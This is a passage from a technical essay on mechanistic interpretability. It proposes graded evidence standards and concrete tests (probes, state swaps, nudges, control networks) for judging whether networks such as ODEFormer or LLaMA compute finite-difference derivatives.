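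| **Rule from the weights:** the weights yield X's formula with bounded error. | The simplified weights reduce to X's formula, and the researcher has calculated an upper limit for the effect of the discarded terms. | An input in the range on which the network departs from the formula by more than this limit. |

To show matching output, a researcher has to compare the network's output with X's answer, not with the true slope. In the sine example, the two differ by only 0.0009 at h = 0.1, so a network that comes within 0.001 of both could be using either the central difference or an exact method. At h = 0.8 they differ by 0.056, which is enough to tell the two methods apart.

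The grades are not strictly ordered. A network can have the stencil of the upwind scheme without computing a difference, because a weighted average of two samples can have the same weights. It can also use differences inside a longer calculation whose output matches no stencil. The proposed standard covers a narrower claim than the intervention criterion of Kantamneni and colleagues, but requires more evidence. The claim is tied to one intermediate, and the tests also include the deletion and the swap between equal intermediates because parasite features can pass an ordinary swap test.

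The error limit for a rule derived from the weights has to account for the division by h. Suppose the samples lie between −1 and 1, and the absolute values of the discarded weights add up to at most 0.001. The difference is then wrong by at most 0.001, but the slope can be wrong by as much as 0.001/h, which is 0.01 at h = 0.1. Measuring the average error over test inputs would not establish these limits.

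*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this grade on small algorithmic tasks. RASP is a family of programming languages that can express what a transformer computes. The researchers rewrote trained transformers as RASP programs and used interventions to find a small part of each program that is enough to perform the task. They often recovered simple programs from networks that also worked on longer inputs than they were trained on. The interventions cover only the inputs the researchers tried, so an error limit would need a separate calculation.

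### Differences inside a language model

The most direct evidence of differencing inside a transformer comes from *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B* (Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tested the language model on lists of 29 whole numbers. No number appeared twice, but after a while the differences between consecutive numbers began to repeat. To predict the 30th number, the model had to find the right difference earlier in the list and add it to the last number.

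A linear probe recovered this change from the hidden state at the number where it first occurred, with an R² above 0.8 after layer 7. The probe failed when Chowdhury and colleagues shuffled the changes or gave it the hidden state at the end of the list.

They then ran the model on a list that repeated the number 100 and replaced its hidden states, one position at a time, with those from a real list. They also transplanted the final position's query, the vector that determines where that position attends. From about layer 14 onwards, replacing the state that held the relevant change made the model more likely to add that change to 100, for example to answer 106 if the change was 6.

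This is good evidence that the difference can be decoded from the hidden state, and much of the evidence needed to show that the model uses it as an intermediate value. It does not show where the subtraction takes place. The hidden state could hold both neighbouring numbers, with the probe subtracting them in the probing experiment and later layers subtracting them in the intervention. The intervention also covered only 100 lists, all of which the model had continued correctly.

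The model's overall accuracy adds little evidence that it implements the algorithm. Its R² was 0.996, but a high R² is easy to get when the numbers range up to 999 and the changes only from −9 to 9. If all the changes are equally common, a forecast that repeats the last number is wrong by 5 on average, compared with 4.3 for the model.

*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) shows why such swaps need matched controls. In one 7-billion-parameter model, removing five attention heads damaged arithmetic with clock times, and restoring the leading head's normal activity on the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. Copying that head's state from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the answer to the addition by 1.21, but copying it from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.34. The head had carried general information about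 the prompt, not an instruction to add. Chowdhury and colleagues' swap is more convincing because it carried a specific number into an unrelated list, but a control with equal changes taken from different lists would strengthen it.

### A transformer built to compute a backward difference

A failed test means little unless the same test succeeds on a network that certainly computes a difference. A researcher can build one by hand:

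1. The hidden state at each position starts with two copies of the current sample x(t), the step size h, and a code for the position.
2. One attention head gives all its weight to the preceding position, multiplies the sample there by −1 and adds the result to the first copy. The first copy becomes x(t) − x(t − h).
3. A later layer divides this difference by h.

For the samples 1.0 and 1.2 with h = 0.1, subtracting 1.0 changes the first copy from 1.2 to 0.2, and dividing by h gives 2. The network has to perform a division in the last step only if h is an input, since a fixed h reduces that step to multiplication by a constant. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022) proves that a single transformer layer can perform this division.

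The subtraction uses two routes. The path around attention (the residual stream) supplies the current sample with a positive sign, and the head supplies the previous one with a negative sign. One softmax head cannot do both, as Duthé and colleagues showed. Suppose it gives sample j the attention weight aⱼ and multiplies every sample by the same learned constant c. Its output is

Σ aⱼ·c·xⱼ.

No aⱼ is negative, so no two coefficients can have opposite signs. The aⱼ sum to 1, so the coefficients sum to c. The coefficients of a finite difference must sum to zero, so c would have to be zero, which would make the output zero. *ZeroS* (2026) describes an attention layer that avoids this limit by subtracting the uniform average from the softmax weights. For example, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.3 and −0.3.

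The proof assumes that the attention weights do not depend on the samples, so it does not rule out a single head that compares the samples in its attention scores. Suppose the head attends only to the last two positions, uses the samples as scores, and transmits +1 from the last position and −1 from the one before. Its output is then tanh(d/2), where d is the last sample minus the one before. Doubling this output gives 0.199 for a difference of 0.2, which is almost right, but 1.52 for a difference of 2. This head is a useful second control because small nudges give it nearly the same stencil as the first network, and only large ones expose the different mechanism.

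The first network can also show how sensitive the tests are. If its head leaks 1% of its attention to each of the two neighboring positions, the weights multiplied by h change from 1 and −1 to 0.99, −0.98 and −0.01. Testing on straight lines cannot reveal the leak, because the altered stencil still gives their exact slope. A nudge test that fails to detect the weight of −0.01 is too coarse to support a claim that the output depends on only two samples.

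### Proxy networks, untrained networks and compiled benchmarks

The tests should also be run on two networks that they should reject. The first is a proxy network whose attention to earlier samples is blocked, trained to output the slope on series that all obey x' = −x. It cannot take a difference, so it has to learn the function −x. A probe for the slope succeeds on the training series, but at t = 0 the network outputs −1 for both 1 + t and 1 − t, whose slopes are 1 and −1. The second is an untrained network of the same design. A test procedure is ready for use when it accepts the hand-built network and rejects these two.

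Networks built by hand or by a compiler have unrealistically simple weights. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformers. In *InterpBench* (2024), Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues point out that most weights in these transformers are zero, so a method that works on them may fail on a trained network. Their benchmark contains 86 transformers with known circuits and more realistic weights, 85 of them based on compiled programs.

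To produce such a network, Gupta and colleagues performed the same state swaps in the program and in the network, and penalised the network when its answers differed from the program's. Parts of the network with no counterpart in the program could still influence the output, so they also swapped the states of those parts and penalised any change in the output. They trained their 16 main models until every swap of both kinds gave the right result on the validation data. Sun and Toneva used this technique to make their 100 variants of each algorithm.

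The same method could produce a benchmark for derivatives. One team would train dozens of networks for each of hypotheses A, B and C, and another would test them without knowing which was which. The share of wrong verdicts would be the procedure's error rate. The threshold for counting a change in output as an effect should be a small fraction of the predicted change. Gupta and colleagues use a threshold of 0.05 for numerical outputs, but at h = 0.1, changing one sample by 0.01 changes a backward difference by only 0.1, so their threshold would miss any weight less than half the size of the stencil's.

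### Signals and measurements for ODEFormer

The AI Safety Camp team's account, *Mechanistic Interpretability Via Learning Differential Equations*, ends with the question of whether ODEFormer uses a simple finite difference or a higher-order scheme. ODEFormer outputs an equation, so a researcher has to read the slope with a probe and test with a state swap whether the decoder depends on that slope.

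The test series have to suit ODEFormer's preprocessing, which rescales the times in every series to run from 1 to 10 and divides each variable by its first value (d'Ascoli et al.). Shortening a series therefore does not reduce the step size, because the rescaling stretches it again. The division also means that nudging the first sample changes all the others. The researcher should use series whose times already run from 1 to 10 and whose variables all start at 1, leave the first sample unchanged, and keep the first and last samples when removing others.

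**Signals.** A one-variable equation x' = f(x) cannot produce oscillations, so a single sine wave lies outside ODEFormer's training data. A two-variable system with x' = −ωy and y' = ωx can oscillate, and both variables can start at 1 if the initial angle is 45°. Because the slope of x is −ω times y, and y is in the input, ω should vary between series, say from 1 to 4. The remaining signals are one-variable series that follow exponential decay, logistic curves or x' = −x².

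Series of 50, 99 and 197 samples have steps of 0.184, 0.092 and 0.046, and all three lengths occur in the training data. For oscillations with ω = 4, a central difference gives slopes that are too small by 8.8%, 2.2% and 0.6% at these steps. For the decay equation x' = −x, it is off by only 0.6% even at the coarsest step. The probe's error would probably hide a difference that small, so the order test depends on the oscillating pairs.

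Noise levels of 0, 1%, 2% and 5% stay within the training range. ODEFormer's training noise is proportional to the value, so the researcher should measure the noise gain where the samples have magnitudes close to 1. At the three step sizes, 1% noise causes errors of about 0.04, 0.08 and 0.15, respectively, in a central difference.

To test uneven sampling, the researcher removes the sample just before the one under study. Fixed central-difference weights then give a slope about 50% too steep. A second version of the test removes half the samples at random, as in training.

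ODEFormer rounds to four significant digits, so a nudge of 0.01 to a value near 1 moves it by at least ten units in the last digit. At the middle step size, a central difference should change by +0.054 when the next sample is nudged, by −0.054 when the previous one is nudged, and not at all when the present one is nudged. Repeating the test with nudges of −0.01 and 0.02 checks that the response is proportional to the nudge. As with any probe, the measured weights depend on both the network and the probe.

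### The state swap and the predictions

The swap uses two series with identical values but different slopes. The base series obeys x' = −0.5x and has 100 samples. The source series obeys x' = −x and has 199. The source decays twice as fast, but its samples are half as far apart, so its first 100 values match the base's. At every base sample, the researcher replaces only the part of the hidden state that encodes the slope with the matching part from the source. The decoder should then output x' = −x if it fits a function to values and slopes, or x' = −0.5x if it gets the decay rate from somewhere else.

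ODEFormer's final selection could hide a successful swap, because x' = −x fits the base series badly. The researcher should therefore record the decoder's candidates before this selection.

The replaced part might also carry the decay rate. To control for this, the researcher can use x' = −0.5x and x' = −x², which both have slope −0.25 at x = 0.5. If the part carries only the slope, swapping it between the two series at that value should not change the output. A change would show that it carries something more. Because one sample has little influence on the final equation, the researcher should compare the decoder's token probabilities.

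A swap that has no effect is informative only if ODEFormer responds to changes at that layer. The AI Safety Camp team found that ODEFormer's solutions stayed stable even after severe changes to its internal states. The researcher should first replace the complete hidden states of all 100 samples and confirm that the decoder outputs the source's equation.

The table lists the results that would favour each hypothesis, with the central difference as the example of A and a smooth fit over a fixed length of time as the example of B.

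| Hypothesis | Slope error for ω = 4 at the three steps | Noise in the slope when the step halves | Preceding sample removed | Nudges of 0.01 at the middle step | Equation after the slope swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: fixed finite difference | 8.8%, 2.2%, 0.6% | Doubles | About 50% too steep | ±0.054 from the two neighbours only | x' = −x |
| B: smooth fit | Nearly constant | Falls by a factor of about 1.4 | Small change | Small responses to many nearby samples | x' = −x |
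| C: equation inferred from the series | At the error floor throughout | Constant or falling | Almost no change | Small responses across the whole series, different for each equation | x' = −0.5x, but swapping the decay rate gives x' = −x |
| D: proxy, such as a copy of y | Independent of the step, but wrong for new values of ω | Constant | No change | A response to the copied sample only | x' = −0.5x |

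A network that uses two neighbours but recomputes the weights from the sample times would behave like A, except when the preceding sample is missing. The researcher should report that such a network uses a short adaptive stencil. ODEFormer's stable performance with missing samples is already evidence against fixed weights, and its tolerance of noise is evidence against any short stencil without smoothing. B and C are therefore the main candidates, and the state swap is the measurement most likely to distinguish them.

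The researcher should write down the table, the layer, the probe and the tolerances before running anything. In his later experiments, Quirke interprets a result of zero only if checks chosen in advance have passed, and he reports a confidence interval with it. For ODEFormer, the checks would be that the unmodified model writes the base equation correctly, that the complete replacement works, and that a random change of the same size does not have the same effect as the slope swap. If all the checks pass but the swap succeeds in none of 50 pairs of series, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate still extends to 7%.

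### Is the standard too strict or too weak?

Trained networks rarely implement a textbook method exactly. Barez and colleagues say that a circuit typically explains 60% to 80% of the variance in a behaviour, and that few circuits are sparse, necessary and sufficient at once. A network might take differences on most inputs and handle the rest differently. Under a demanding standard, a researcher might never be able to say that the network implements any algorithm, even though "it mostly takes differences" would be true and useful.

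This objection is strong against a single pass mark but much weaker against graded claims that state a range and tolerance. For example, the claim that a network's stencil matches the algorithm's to within 5% for step sizes between 0.05 and 0.2 can be true even if the network is untidy. A model such as ODEFormer may still be unable to reach the highest grade, because its softmax and feed-forward layers make its weights hard to simplify. This is a real drawback, but lowering the standard would only make "implements" less informative.

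The opposite objection is that the tests rule out only the rival explanations that someone has thought of. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings that look and weigh the same, though one is magnetised. An observer without a magnet has no reason to suspect a difference. Méloux and colleagues found many valid explanations for one tiny network, so larger networks are likely to have rival explanations that nobody has listed.

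Omitting a rival is the more serious problem, because readers can't detect it from the claim as they can a loose tolerance. How much it matters depends on the grade. Claims that a quantity can be decoded or that outputs match depend heavily on the list of rivals. Nudging every sample measures the whole stencil regardless of what produced it, so the remaining rivals are computations with the same stencil. A rule derived from the weights depends least on the list. For the other grades, asking a sceptical colleague to add rivals before the experiment takes little effort and reduces the risk of missing one, but doesn't eliminate it.

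### Reporting partial implementation

Suppose a network computes the slope as 0.8 times the central difference plus 0.2 times the value of a stored equation, x' = −x. The two parts nearly agree on the network's training series, so ordinary data will not separate them, however much there is. The lines 1 + t and 1 − t separate them because, at t = 0, the central difference is +1 for the first line and −1 for the second, while the stored equation gives −1 for both. The network therefore outputs 0.6 and −1.0. Half the difference between these outputs is 0.8, the weight on the central difference, and half their sum is −0.2, the contribution of the stored equation.

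A network that switches between methods can give the same average. If it used the central difference on 80% of rising lines and the stored equation on the rest, its mean output would also be 0.6, but the individual outputs would be +1 and −1. Researchers should publish the distribution of outputs as well as the mean. If the network switches, they should also describe the inputs on which it switches.

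Barez and colleagues measure how much performance is lost when they remove the components behind the behaviour, and how much remains when they disable everything else. They compare both results with those for an equal number of randomly chosen components. Both figures belong in the report, because a backup mechanism can keep the loss small even if the components suffice on their own.

For the mixed network, an adequate statement might read: "For steps from 0.05 to 0.2 and noise up to 2%, the slope equals 0.8 times the central difference plus 0.2 times −x, to within 3%. We do not know the source of the remaining error." The shorter statement, "the network implements a central difference", would be false.
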